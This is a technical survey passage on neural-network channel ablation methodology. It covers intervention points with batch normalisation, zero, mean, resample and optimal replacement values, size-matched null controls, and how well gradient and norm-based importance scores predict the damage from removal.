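Before ablating a channel, a researcher must decide where in the network to intervene, which values to substitute, what to record and what to compare the damage with. Each decision can change the channel's rank. The choice of substitute can also change the sign of the channel's importance, so that the channel seems to count against an answer with one substitute and in favour of it with another.

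### Where to intervene

A researcher can remove a channel by changing its activations or the weights that produce them. Morcos and colleagues overwrite the activations, while Zhou and colleagues set a filter's weights and its bias (an added constant) to zero. In AlexNet, which has no batch normalisation, both methods can produce the same all-zero channel.

With batch normalisation, they can give different results. A filter with zero weights outputs 0 at every position, and for $x = 0$ the batch-normalisation formula gives

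$$y = \beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}$$

If a channel has $\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0.2$, a stored mean of $\mu = -0.5$ and a stored standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.5$, then setting its filter's weights to zero makes the channel equal 1.2 everywhere, ignoring $\epsilon$. *Operation-Aware Soft Channel Pruning using Differentiable Masks* (2020) treats the output of batch normalisation as normally distributed with mean $\beta$ and variance $\gamma^2$. On that assumption, the intact channel averages 0.51 after the ReLU and exceeds 1.2 at only 16% of positions. Zeroing the filter therefore makes the channel active everywhere, at more than twice its intact average.

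| Intervention | Channel after the ReLU, at every position |
|---|---|
| Set the filter's weights to 0 | 1.2 |
| Set the filter's weights and $\beta$ to 0 | 1.0 |
| Set $\gamma$ to 0 | 0.2 |
| Set $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to 0 | 0 |
| Overwrite the channel with 0 after the ReLU | 0 |
| Overwrite the channel with its mean after the ReLU | 0.51 |

Persand, Anderson and Gregg (2022) assume in *Domino Saliency Metrics* that pruning a channel sets its normalisation parameters to zero along with its weights. Zeroing $\beta$ alone is not enough because the stored mean still contributes 1.0, as the second row of the table shows.

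Setting only $\gamma$ to zero leaves the channel with the constant output $\max(0, \beta)$. This is mean ablation before the ReLU, because $\beta$ is the channel's mean there. It gives 0.2, whereas mean ablation after the ReLU gives 0.51. In *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018) train networks so that many channels become constant in this way, then delete those channels. To preserve the effect of each deleted channel, they multiply its constant by the sum of the weights that each filter in the next layer applies to the channel, and add the result to that filter's bias. The correction is exact except at the borders of the grid, where many layers pad their input with zeros.

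In a network with residual connections, overwriting a channel after one addition removes it only until the next block adds new values to it. To delete the channel permanently, a researcher has to remove every filter that writes to it, in all the blocks that share it. Persand and colleagues keep or remove these filters as a group, which they score by adding up the filters' individual scores.

The network also has to be in evaluation mode, so that batch normalisation uses its stored statistics. In training mode, it uses the statistics of the current batch. The zeroed filter's output in the example would then have a mean of 0, and its channel would equal 0.2 instead of 1.2. Later layers would also renormalise their channels, which could hide some of the damage. Captum's *Feature Ablation to Inspect ResNet Decisions*, a tutorial for a software library that computes importance scores, switches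 to evaluation mode as soon as it loads the network.

Pruning researchers sometimes want this kind of correction. *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation* (2026) uses 64 images to rescale the channels of a pruned network and, optionally, to shift their biases so that their original means are restored. It then recomputes the batch-normalisation statistics. This helps produce a good small network, but it is unsuitable for finding out what a channel did in the original network because it changes the other channels too.

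### What to put in its place

Researchers usually replace a removed channel's activations with zero, the channel's mean over a dataset, or its activations on another image (resample ablation). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, uses zero for its main experiments but calls it an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Ghorbani and Zou chose the mean because it blocks the information in a filter's output while preserving the average signal the layer passes on.

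The four-channel example shows how much can depend on this choice. Channel 4 has an activation of 1 on the cat photograph, and each unit of activation lowers the margin by 1.5. Suppose its activation is 0 on half the images in the dataset and 4 on the other half, so its mean is 2.

| Replacement for channel 4 | New activation | Margin | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.5 | |
| Zero | 0 | 4.0 | +1.5 |
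| Mean | 2 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| Resample, from an image where it is silent | 0 | 4.0 | +1.5 |
| Resample, from an image where it is active | 4 | −2.0 | −4.5 |

Channel 4 counts against "cat" under zero ablation but in favour of it under mean ablation, and both results are correct. Zero ablation measures the effect of the channel being active at all, and any activation in this channel lowers the margin. Mean ablation measures the effect of the channel departing from its usual activation of 2, and an activation of 1 lowers the margin less than 2 would.

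Resampling gives an average margin of 1.0, the same as mean ablation, because the margin is a linear function of this channel. Accuracy still differs, because half of the resampled values change the answer to "dog" and the mean never does. The average loss is 1.07 with resampling and 0.31 with mean ablation.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) explains such differences by separating two kinds of harm. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the substitute value, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or put the network into a state it never reached in training. Giving channel 4 a value of 4 is spoofing, because it adds strong evidence for "dog" that is not in the photograph.

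To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace the component with whichever constant does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(X; a),\, M(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the network's normal output on input $X$, $M(X; a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two. No other substitute that is independent of the input does less damage on average. The expected damage from a random substitute is an average of the damage from different constants, and an average cannot be lower than the lowest value in it.

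Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on the language model GPT-2-small, using sentences that it had to complete with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. They attribute the rest of the damage from those methods to spoofing. They also compared how each method ranked the components with a reference ranking, for which they replaced each component's activations with those from a copy of the sentence with different names. This replacement changes little except the information the task requires. The rank correlation with the reference was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for optimal ablation.

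Optimal ablation has drawbacks too. The best constant has no formula, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean. In ResNet-50, that would mean a separate search for each of 22,720 channels. The method also needs a dataset, because on a single photograph the best constant for a pooled activation is its actual value, and the damage is zero.

The choice of replacement values matters even more in tests of sufficiency, which replace most of the network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) selects the parts of a transformer that matter for a prediction. Removing those parts gave results that agreed to within seven points across zero, mean and resample ablation. Keeping only those parts and replacing everything else preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. A claim that a few channels are sufficient could depend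 as heavily on the choice of replacement values.

### Zero against the mean on CIFAR-10

In convolutional networks, replacing a channel with its mean activation can hurt accuracy more than replacing it with zeros. Morcos and colleagues compared the two on 11-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, measuring accuracy as they removed more channels. They computed a separate mean for each position in a channel's grid. Accuracy fell significantly less with zeros, so they used zeros in all their other experiments. They note that pruning researchers generally do the same.

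One possible explanation, proposed by Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, is that a neuron has a default value, typically zero, which it takes when the input contains nothing relevant to it. Ablation would then do harm both by removing information and by adding noise, which grows with the distance between the substitute value and the default.

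Many ReLU channels output exactly zero at most positions. If $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = -1$, the normal approximation puts 84% of positions at zero after the ReLU, with a mean of 0.083 over all positions. Zero ablation leaves those 84% unchanged, while mean ablation raises them all to 0.083. This hardly matters for one channel, but Morcos and colleagues removed many at once, and the small activations may add up in the next layer. They also used a separate mean for each position, which could impose the same blurred average pattern on every image.

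This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The mean is the constant with the smallest average squared distance from the channel's real values. If damage grew with the square of the change in those values, replacing channels with their means would do the least damage, however many channels a researcher removed. Zero can do less damage only if later layers respond in some other way, for example to whether a channel is on or off.

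Many researchers consider zero ablation harsher than mean ablation in transformers. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) attributes this to the residual stream, which all components read from and write to. Replacing even an irrelevant component's output with zeros can therefore give later components unfamiliar input, while replacing it with its mean still supplies what they normally receive. In the paper's experiments, zero ablation required more components to preserve good performance.

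How closely zero ablation agrees with mean ablation depends largely on how far a model's mean activations are from zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) correlates the damage from the two methods in seven language models. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models whose mean activations are very close to zero, but 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means are often far from zero. Pochinkov and colleagues found similar agreement in a vision transformer. Ablating half of its attention neurons lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 48.7% with either zeros or means, and to about 39% with activations from images of random pixels.

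The 2018 result for CIFAR-10 is therefore not a general rule. A researcher can check whether the choice matters by running both ablations and comparing the two rankings.

### States that training never produced

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) set filter weights to zero in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but remark that "ablation is not removal". The filter stays in place, and zeroing its weights pushes later activations away from their normal range. Some of the damage may come from this shift.

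Resampling does not fully avoid the problem, even though it uses only values that the channel takes on real images. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric argument. Suppose that two activations, plotted as a point, always fall within a circle of radius $r$. One image's point is at the far right of the circle and another's is at the very top. Combining the first image's horizontal value with the second image's vertical value gives a point at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the circle. Each value is normal on its own, but the network never produces the two together. Channels for a car's wheels and its body might be related in this way.

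Grant and colleagues also construct a small network in which an unnatural state produces a misleading result. One of its hidden units computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

On natural inputs of class A, the four activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0). The unit outputs 0 on these inputs and on natural inputs of class B. When the researchers add the average difference between the classes to a class B input, the activations become (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), the unit outputs 0.5, and the decision changes to class A. The decision changes only because of a unit that outputs 0 on every natural input, even though the experiment seems to confirm that the added direction carries the evidence for class A.

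An unnatural state is harmless if the change does not affect later computations. In the four-channel example, channel 1 could take any value without affecting the margin, so changing it is harmless for a claim about the margin. It is not harmless for a claim about the cat logit, which would change. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations from their natural distribution, and suggest checking which ReLUs it switches on or off.

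### What to record

Shah and colleagues record the correct class's margin over the highest-scoring other class, so the value is negative when the network is wrong.

With many classes, the strongest rival may change during the ablation. If removing a channel from a cat photograph weakens "dog" but strengthens "fox", the margin over "dog" rises while the margin over the strongest rival may fall. Reports of the damage should state whether the rival stays fixed.

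The result of an ablation also depends on the target class. In the Captum tutorial, which removes image regions rather than channels, the television monitors in a photograph count slightly against "wine bottle" but are the strongest evidence for "monitor".

Overall accuracy can hide changes in both directions. If ablating a channel makes 30 correct predictions wrong and 30 wrong predictions correct, accuracy stays the same. Recording the result for each image with and without the ablation shows both counts.

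### Random channels as a control

Damage from removing the top 20 channels is little evidence of their importance if removing any 20 would do the same, so the simplest control is to remove an equal number of random channels. When Ghorbani and Zou removed the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values from Inception-v3, accuracy fell from 74% to 38%, and with 20 removed it fell to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy.

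Zhou and colleagues used a similar control for single classes. They removed units from AlexNet one at a time, always choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units this way lowered class accuracy by about 28 points on average, while removing random sets had a negligible effect. The search selects units by the same accuracy it is trying to reduce, so it also picks up chance fluctuations. Measuring the final drop on images not used in the search would remove this bias.

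Comparison with random units can also undermine a result. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* selects the 1% of units in each language model that respond most to a grammatical rule. Replacing their activations with an average value lowered accuracy by a mean of 7.88%, but doing the same to random units lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the drop would have occurred with any units. The experiment used the same average value for every unit, which may have been unnatural for many of them.

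Removing random channels is a fair comparison only if it disturbs the network about as much as removing the high-ranking ones. Channels from another layer may affect the output less, regardless of rank. Within a layer, a high-ranking channel may simply be more active, so setting it to zero makes a bigger change. A stricter control therefore has to use channels from the same layer whose removal causes a similar-sized change.

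### Size-matched nulls

A size-matched null is a disturbance at the same layer and of the same size as the ablation, but unrelated to what the removed part computed. In the four-channel example, zero ablation lowers channel 2 by 2 and the margin by 2. Lowering each of the other channels by 2 changes the margin by 0 for channel 1, −2 for channel 3 and +3 for channel 4. These changes average +0.33, so removing channel 2 leaves the margin 2.33 points lower than the average null does.

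The last of these nulls sets channel 4 to −1, which a ReLU layer cannot produce. Raising the channel by 2 instead, from 1 to 3, gives a possible activation and lowers the margin by 3. The average null then becomes −1.67, and removing channel 2 is only 0.33 points worse than that average, so the result depends heavily on how the researcher constructs the null.

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) apply the method to full-sized image classifiers. They remove whole blocks rather than convolutional channels, and leave MambaVision's initial convolutional stages unchanged. The later stages combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which scan the image as a sequence.

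Mean ablation replaces a block's output $x$ with its mean $\bar{x}$, which adds the difference $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$ to the residual stream. The null adds the same numbers in shuffled order, so that each channel receives a change meant for another. The size of the disturbance stays the same at every position. Kousar and Zia repeat this with ten different shuffles, on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and define the content effect as

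$$C = \text{accuracy with the null} - \text{accuracy with the real ablation}$$

A positive value means that the real ablation does more damage than a disturbance of the same size.

In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a single block lowered accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 points, and the nulls did almost the same damage. The rank correlation between removal damage and null damage was 0.83 across the 12 blocks. The average content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016, and only one block had a significant positive effect, of 0.19 points. Removing the block that ordinary ablation ranks first lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, but its nulls lowered it by 1.29. The block ranks high because it is at a sensitive place in the network, where any disturbance of that size would do similar damage.

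Two vision transformers without Mamba blocks served as controls, to show that the test can detect content effects where they exist.

| Model | Average damage per block (points) | Blocks with a significant content effect | Largest positive and negative effect (points) | Content effect relative to damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 1 of 12 | +0.19 / none significant | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 8 of 12 | +1.01 / −1.25 | 0.24 |
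| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 7 of 12 | +4.22 / −8.75 | 0.91 |

MambaVision's content effects are tiny, but the last column shows that they are about as large as Swin-T's relative to the damage. MambaVision is unusual mainly because removing any one block hardly affects it. Kousar and Zia found much larger content effects when they removed whole groups of blocks.

The negative effects in the table show a weakness of the method. In DeiT-Small's first layer, performance fell 1.4 points under the real ablation and 10.1 under the shuffled version. Shuffling can move large changes into channels that normally have small values, which makes the null itself unnatural. As a check, Kousar and Zia ran a second null on MambaVision that keeps each change in its own channel but flips the sign of about half the changes. It gave nearly the same average content effect, −0.005 points. They also tried resampling, which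 did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of the 12 blocks. But resampling is not a size-matched control. It adds the variation of a second image to that of the first, which makes the disturbance about $\sqrt{2}$ times as large.

The nulls also need to be repeated. The estimated content effect in the first block of Swin-T fell from 1.65 points with one shuffle to 0.32 with ten. The mean also has to come from suitable images. When Kousar and Zia enlarged the input images to 384 pixels, the average content effect was 0.23 points with recomputed means but disappeared with means from the original 224-pixel images.

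The damage from removing a single convolutional channel may also depend mostly on location, but this shouldn't be assumed without running the same shuffling test. In a standard ResNet, a suitable place for the test is the end of a block, just before the residual addition. There is no ReLU between the last batch normalisation and the addition, so negative values are normal there and a shuffled change does not create activations with an impossible sign.

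## How well cheap scores predict the damage from removal

Researchers can check an importance score that takes little compute by removing each channel in turn and comparing the score with the measured damage. Gradient-based scores have rank correlations above 0.93 with the damage on three large ImageNet networks. Weight norms, batch-normalisation scales and mean activations predict it well on some networks and badly on others. But a gradient score is an estimate of what removal will do, so part of its agreement with the measured damage follows from how the score is defined.

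### The remove-each-channel test

In a 2016 paper, Molchanov and colleagues trained VGG-16 to recognise 200 species of bird, removed each of its 4,224 channels in turn, and recorded the change in loss on nearly 6,000 training images. They call the ranking by measured damage the "oracle". One such ranking takes about 25 million forward passes, so pruning researchers look for substitutes.

In the two plotted layers, many channels made almost no difference when removed, a few raised the loss considerably, and some lowered it slightly. The loss with all channels in place was only 0.00461, so no removal could lower it by more than that.

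The oracle ranking has two versions. One ranks channels by the signed change in loss when each is removed, so channels whose removal lowers the loss are removed first. The other ranks them by the absolute change in loss. Unexpectedly, pruning by absolute change kept accuracy higher. Removing a channel still changes the network's state, even when removing it alone lowers the loss, and these changes accumulate as more channels are removed.

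Their later comparisons therefore use the absolute change, and their 2019 paper squares it, which produces the same order. Both measures are seriously limited for explaining a decision because they give the same rank to a channel that supports the right answer and one that opposes it equally strongly.

### Rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings of $N$ channels agree. To calculate it, take the difference between each channel's two ranks, square these differences and add them up. If the total is $D$, the correlation is

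$$S = 1 - \frac{6D}{N^3 - N}$$

It equals 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The example below compares two quickly computed scores, X and Y, with the measured damage from removing five channels.

| Channel | Rise in loss on removal | Rank by damage | Rank by score X | Rank by score Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
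| B | 0.20 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.03 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 0.02 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 0.01 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

For score X, the squared differences are 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 6, so $S = 1 - 36/120 = 0.7$. Score Y also gets 0.7, because its squared differences are 0, 0, 4, 1 and 1. But X ranks the most damaging channel third, while Y's errors are all among channels that hardly matter. Either score is adequate for choosing the two least important channels to delete, but Y is better for finding the two channels the network depends on most, and the correlation doesn't show this difference.

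Some studies instead use Kendall's correlation, which is the number of pairs of channels that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Both scores in the example get $(8-2)/10 = 0.6$. Other studies use Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the values, rather than the ranks, come to a straight line.

### Gradients against norms and activations

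In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues compared their gradient score with several alternatives on two networks. Four of the five tests used a network first trained on ImageNet and then adapted to classify birds or flowers. The table gives rank correlations between each score and the absolute change in loss, computed separately in each layer and then averaged. OBD stands for Optimal Brain Damage, an older score based on the second derivative of the loss.

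| Network and task | Weight norm | Mean activation | Standard deviation of activation | Share of zeros | OBD | Gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, birds | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
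| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Gradient times activation predicts the damage best in all four adapted networks. On ImageNet, it only ties with OBD and barely beats the weight norm, which needs no images. This may be because adapting a network changes its weights only slightly, so their norms still reflect what mattered for ImageNet. That would explain the low values in the weight-norm column for birds and flowers, but not why mean activation predicts the damage so poorly on ImageNet.

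The averages also don't show differences between layers. On VGG-16 with birds, the gradient score reached 0.95 in the first layer but only 0.54 in the eighth. In the last convolutional layer it reached 0.77, the same as mean activation. Combining the two scores improved the result almost not at all.

Molchanov and colleagues repeated the test in 2019 on three networks trained on ImageNet, using a few thousand images. Their new score is the squared gradient at a gate placed after batch normalisation. Each cell in the table below gives the rank correlation across all tested layers, followed by the average correlation within single layers.

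| Score | ResNet-101 | VGG11 with batch normalisation | DenseNet-201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the gate | 0.965 / 0.870 | 0.999 / 0.974 | 0.932 / 0.849 |
| Gradient × activation (2016 version) | 0.287 / 0.586 | 0.968 / 0.581 | 0.472 / 0.699 |
| Weight norm | 0.587 / 0.651 | 0.812 / 0.603 | 0.300 / 0.737 |
| Batch-normalisation scale | 0.807 / 0.405 | 0.257 / 0.438 | 0.597 / 0.471 |

The gate score predicts the damage from removal best in every comparison. The paper concludes that weight norms and batch-normalisation scales represent importance poorly, but their results are uneven. On ResNet-101, the batch-normalisation scale has a correlation of 0.807 overall but only 0.405 within layers. A score can have a high overall correlation by identifying which layers matter most, even if it ranks the channels within each layer badly. Weight norms show the reverse pattern on DenseNet-201,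 with a correlation of 0.737 within layers but 0.300 overall, because the norms of different layers are on different scales.

On VGG11, the gate score ranked channels over all layers in almost exactly the order of the damage caused by removing them (rank correlation 0.999), but the scores were not proportional to that damage (Pearson correlation 0.798).

Moving the gate from after batch normalisation to before it reduced the correlation from 0.955 to 0.275 for the first convolution in each block of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. In training mode, batch normalisation cancels any small change in a channel's scale, so the gradient at a gate placed before it is close to zero even for an important channel.

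Squaring can hide a score's weakness in pruning. On the same ResNet-18, OBD's squared estimates had a correlation of 0.901 with the measured importance over all layers, but OBD performed poorly when the researchers pruned with its signed estimates, as its inventors prescribed.

### When training converges

Prakash, Storer and colleagues (2018) reported a less favourable result for gradient times activation in *RePr*, a method that temporarily removes filters during training. In small networks trained on CIFAR-10, they measured each filter's importance by the drop in test accuracy when they set it to zero. Early in training, the gradient score's agreement with this measure was close to the 0.73 that Molchanov and colleagues had reported, but it fell considerably as the networks converged. They explain that a filter which has settled on a useful feature no longer receives large gradients, so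 its score is low even though removing it would reduce accuracy.

Small gradients cannot be the whole explanation, because shrinking all gradients by the same factor would not change the ranking. The VGG-16 that Molchanov and colleagues tested on birds had also converged, with a training loss of 0.00461, and still gave a correlation of 0.73.

Gradient scores can rank channels differently from removal if gradients shrink more on some images than on others. Suppose a network with two classes has a margin of 8 on one image, and channel P supplies 6 of it. At that margin the loss is almost flat, so the gradient predicts that removing P will raise the loss by only 0.002. The actual rise is 0.127, because the margin falls to 2, where the loss is much steeper. On a second image the margin is 1, and channel Q supplies 0.1 of it. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.027 for Q, close to the true 0.028.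 The gradient score therefore ranks Q far above P, although removing P does far more damage. Such reversals can occur more often when a network classifies more images with great confidence.

Prakash and colleagues got better agreement from a score that uses no gradients. It measures how much a filter's weights overlap with those of the other filters in its layer, and treats filters with the most overlap as the least important. In trained networks, it correlated with the measured drops in test accuracy at 0.38 by value and 0.58 by rank, the best of the scores they compared. They tested small networks and measured accuracy, so their results do not overturn the 2019 results for loss on ImageNet. But the weaker performance of the other scores shows that a researcher should repeat the check on the network and outcome of interest before relying on a gradient score.

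### Filters that decide single images

The pruning studies average damage over many images. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested scores on individual images, using an Inception network and 100 ImageNet validation images. For each image, they removed the ten filters with the highest conductance, one at a time, and recorded the drop in the predicted class's logit. They repeated this for three other scores, including internal influence, which averages the gradient along the path from a black image to the photograph but does not multiply it by the change in activation.

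| Score | Pearson correlation with the drop in the logit |
|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 |
| Conductance | 0.79 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 |
| Activation | 0.07 |

For each image, these figures cover only the ten filters, out of 5,484, that each score ranked highest. The test therefore shows how well a score orders its own top filters, but not whether filters it ranked lower matter more.

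A second test removed filters cumulatively. Removing filters in order of conductance changed the predicted class after an average of 3.7 removals, and only three images needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five of 100 images.

Conductance did better than gradient times activation in a third test, which involved no removal. The researchers used each score to select a few filters for a group of five classes, then trained a simple classifier on those filters alone. With five filters, accuracy over four such groups was 68.9% for conductance, 56.9% for gradient times activation and 46.5% for activation. With 20 filters, it was 87.8% for conductance and 84.4% for gradient times activation. Which score is better therefore depends on whether the aim is to predict the effect of removing filters or to find filters that distinguish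 classes.

### Single weights and a narrow band at the top

A July 2026 study, *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, examines the magnitude of single weights, which it calls neurons. A filter contains hundreds or thousands of weights, so the results do not directly test the norm of a whole filter. The study uses LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, a set of 60,000 images in 100 classes.

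The first experiment set each weight to zero in turn and measured test accuracy. It then compared the 10% of weights with the largest absolute values to the 10% whose removal reduced accuracy the most. The two groups shared at most slightly more than 25% of their weights, against about 10% expected by chance. In an additional test with LeNet on charts of futures prices, the overlap was 42%.

Noise probably lowers these figures. On a test set of 6,000 images, accuracy can change only in steps of 0.017 points, and ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. Most removals must therefore produce the same few values, which makes the ranking by damage largely arbitrary. According to the paper, removing single weights from large networks has effects close to noise. The figures for the other tenths are also hard to interpret, because under the paper's published formula the ten overlaps should add up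 to 1,000%, but those in the futures test add up to 129%. This discrepancy does not affect the figure for the top tenth.

The second experiment disturbs all the weights in one tenth at once. Multiplying or dividing changes the largest weights most, so adding or subtracting a constant is a fairer comparison. Across the two ResNets and both datasets, doing this to the top tenth lowered accuracy by between 16 and 45 points, compared with 2 to 11 points for a random tenth. Changing most of the lower tenths did about as much damage as changing random weights, or less. However, in ResNet-18 on Mini-ImageNet, subtraction lowered accuracy by 21.37 points in each of three low-weight tenths, more than it did in the top tenth. The paper gives no estimates of variance and describes such effects as unconfirmed.

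In the third experiment, the researchers set one tenth of the weights to zero, froze them there and retrained the rest for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data. Both ResNets recovered on CIFAR-10 unless the zeroed weights were the top tenth. Accuracy then stayed near 10%, no better than guessing. By dividing the weights more finely, the researchers traced this failure to a narrow band around the top 0.1%. The networks recovered almost fully when other parts of the top tenth were removed.

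The paper suggests that these weights occupy critical positions in the network, or that removing so many large weights destroys too much capacity. Another possible explanation, which the paper does not address, is that the ranking included the batch-normalisation scales. These usually start at 1 and are much larger than filter weights. ResNet-18 has 4,800 of them, about 0.04% of its parameters, so most would fall within the top 0.1%. Freezing all the scales in its first normalisation layer at zero would make the output identical for every image, and retraining the other weights could not fix this. LeNet-5, which normally has no batch normalisation, stayed above chance accuracy. Repeating the experiment with filter weights alone would show whether the scales were responsible.

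### Scores that do not estimate the loss

Some recent scores describe a channel's place among the other channels in its layer. Wang (2026), in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*, records each channel's responses to a sample of images before and after the activation function. Two graphs then connect channels that respond similarly, one graph for the responses before the function and one for those after it. For any assignment $x$ of one number to each channel, the method computes

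$$R(x) = \frac{x^T L_{\text{in}}\, x}{x^T L_{\text{out}}\, x}$$

where the matrices $L_{\text{in}}$ and $L_{\text{out}}$ describe the connections in the two graphs. The numerator is large if connected channels in the first graph have very different numbers, and the denominator does the same for the second. The assignments with the highest ratios show where the layer has most changed the relations between channels. A channel scores highly if its numbers in these assignments differ greatly from those of its neighbours in the first graph.

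Wang tested the score on LeNet-5 with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Removing small groups of high-scoring units reduced accuracy by 0.719 points more on average than removing low-scoring groups, with a p-value of $3.7 \times 10^{-13}$. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-value does not show how accurately the score ranks channels. In this test, Wang did not report a rank correlation, remove single channels, or compare the score with norms or gradients.

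A larger test on single channels gave less encouraging results for similar scores. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) removed 2,720 channels one at a time from networks trained on CIFAR-100. A score based on how little of the input's variation a channel captures had a correlation of 0.125 with low damage. Adding a measure of how well a few other channels in the layer could reproduce the removed channel raised the correlation to 0.171. Both correlations are weak, but the improvement suggests that damage depends partly on how well the rest of the layer can replace the channel.

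This also helps to explain why a channel's relevance to the task poorly predicts the damage from removing it. Safaai and colleagues measure relevance by how closely a channel's average activation follows the margin of the correct class. Removing a highly relevant channel may do little damage if others carry the same information. In the earlier 2016 comparison, the damage from removing a channel in VGG-16 had a correlation of only 0.28 with the information that the channel's activations give about the label.

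### Why high agreement is partly built in

Gradient times activation estimates how the loss would change if a channel's activations were set to zero. Setting each channel to zero in turn measures this change directly. High agreement between the two shows that the loss is close enough to linear between the original activations and zero for the estimate to preserve the ranking of channels. It does not show that zero was the right replacement value or that loss was the right outcome to measure.

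Channel 4 of the four-channel example, which counts against "cat" under zero ablation and in favour of it under mean ablation, makes the point. A gradient can estimate either effect. To estimate the fall in the margin when a value $r$ replaces the activation $a$, multiply the gradient $g$ by the change:

$$\text{estimated fall} = g\,(a - r)$$

For channel 4, $g = -1.5$ and $a = 1$, so the estimate is −1.5 when the replacement is zero and +1.5 when it is the mean, $r = 2$. Each estimate exactly matches its own test, so we can't use the agreement to decide which replacement was right.

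An estimate and the test used to check it can both miss the same effect, as gradients and single removals do in the saturated example. Dhamdhere and colleagues warned that their own comparison would artificially favour gradient times activation, because removing filters one at a time is much like computing a gradient. Gradient times activation did come first. Scores that do not approximate removal, such as Wang's or class selectivity, lack this advantage, so any agreement between them and the test is more informative.

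Success with single channels does not guarantee success with groups either. Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2020), in *OrthoReg*, removed random groups of filters from a VGG-13 trained on CIFAR-100 and compared the squared change in loss with the sum of the filters' individual scores. If $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the estimated changes for two filters, the estimate for removing both is

$$(t_1 + t_2)^2 = t_1^2 + t_2^2 + 2t_1t_2$$

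Adding the individual scores leaves out the last term. The correlation fell to nearly zero as the groups grew from 10% towards 40% of all filters, but it stayed high in a version of the network that Lubana and colleagues had trained to keep its filters' weights from overlapping.

A further problem for pruning is that even a score that perfectly predicted the immediate damage would be a poor guide to which pruned network will perform best after retraining. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, pruned networks in many different ways, retrained them, and compared the loss just after pruning with the final test accuracy. If low damage identified the best filters to remove, the correlation would be strongly negative. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.02 for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, 0.01 for VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 and 0.19 for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. This objection does not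 affect the use of removal to study a trained network whose weights stay fixed.

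## Damage to overall accuracy, to single classes and to single images

A channel that hardly affects accuracy over a whole test set can be vital for a few classes, so it can rank near the bottom by overall damage and near the top by damage to single classes. This became clear in a dispute over class selectivity, which began in 2018 when two studies removed single channels and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

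### Class selectivity and overall loss

Class selectivity measures how much more a channel responds to its favourite class than to the others. Morcos and colleagues average each channel's grid to get one number per image, average those numbers over the test images of each class, and compute

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest class average and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the average over all the other classes. A channel that averages 3 on its favourite class and 1 on the rest scores 0.5. The score is 0 for a channel that responds equally to all classes, and 1 for a channel that is silent on every image outside one class.

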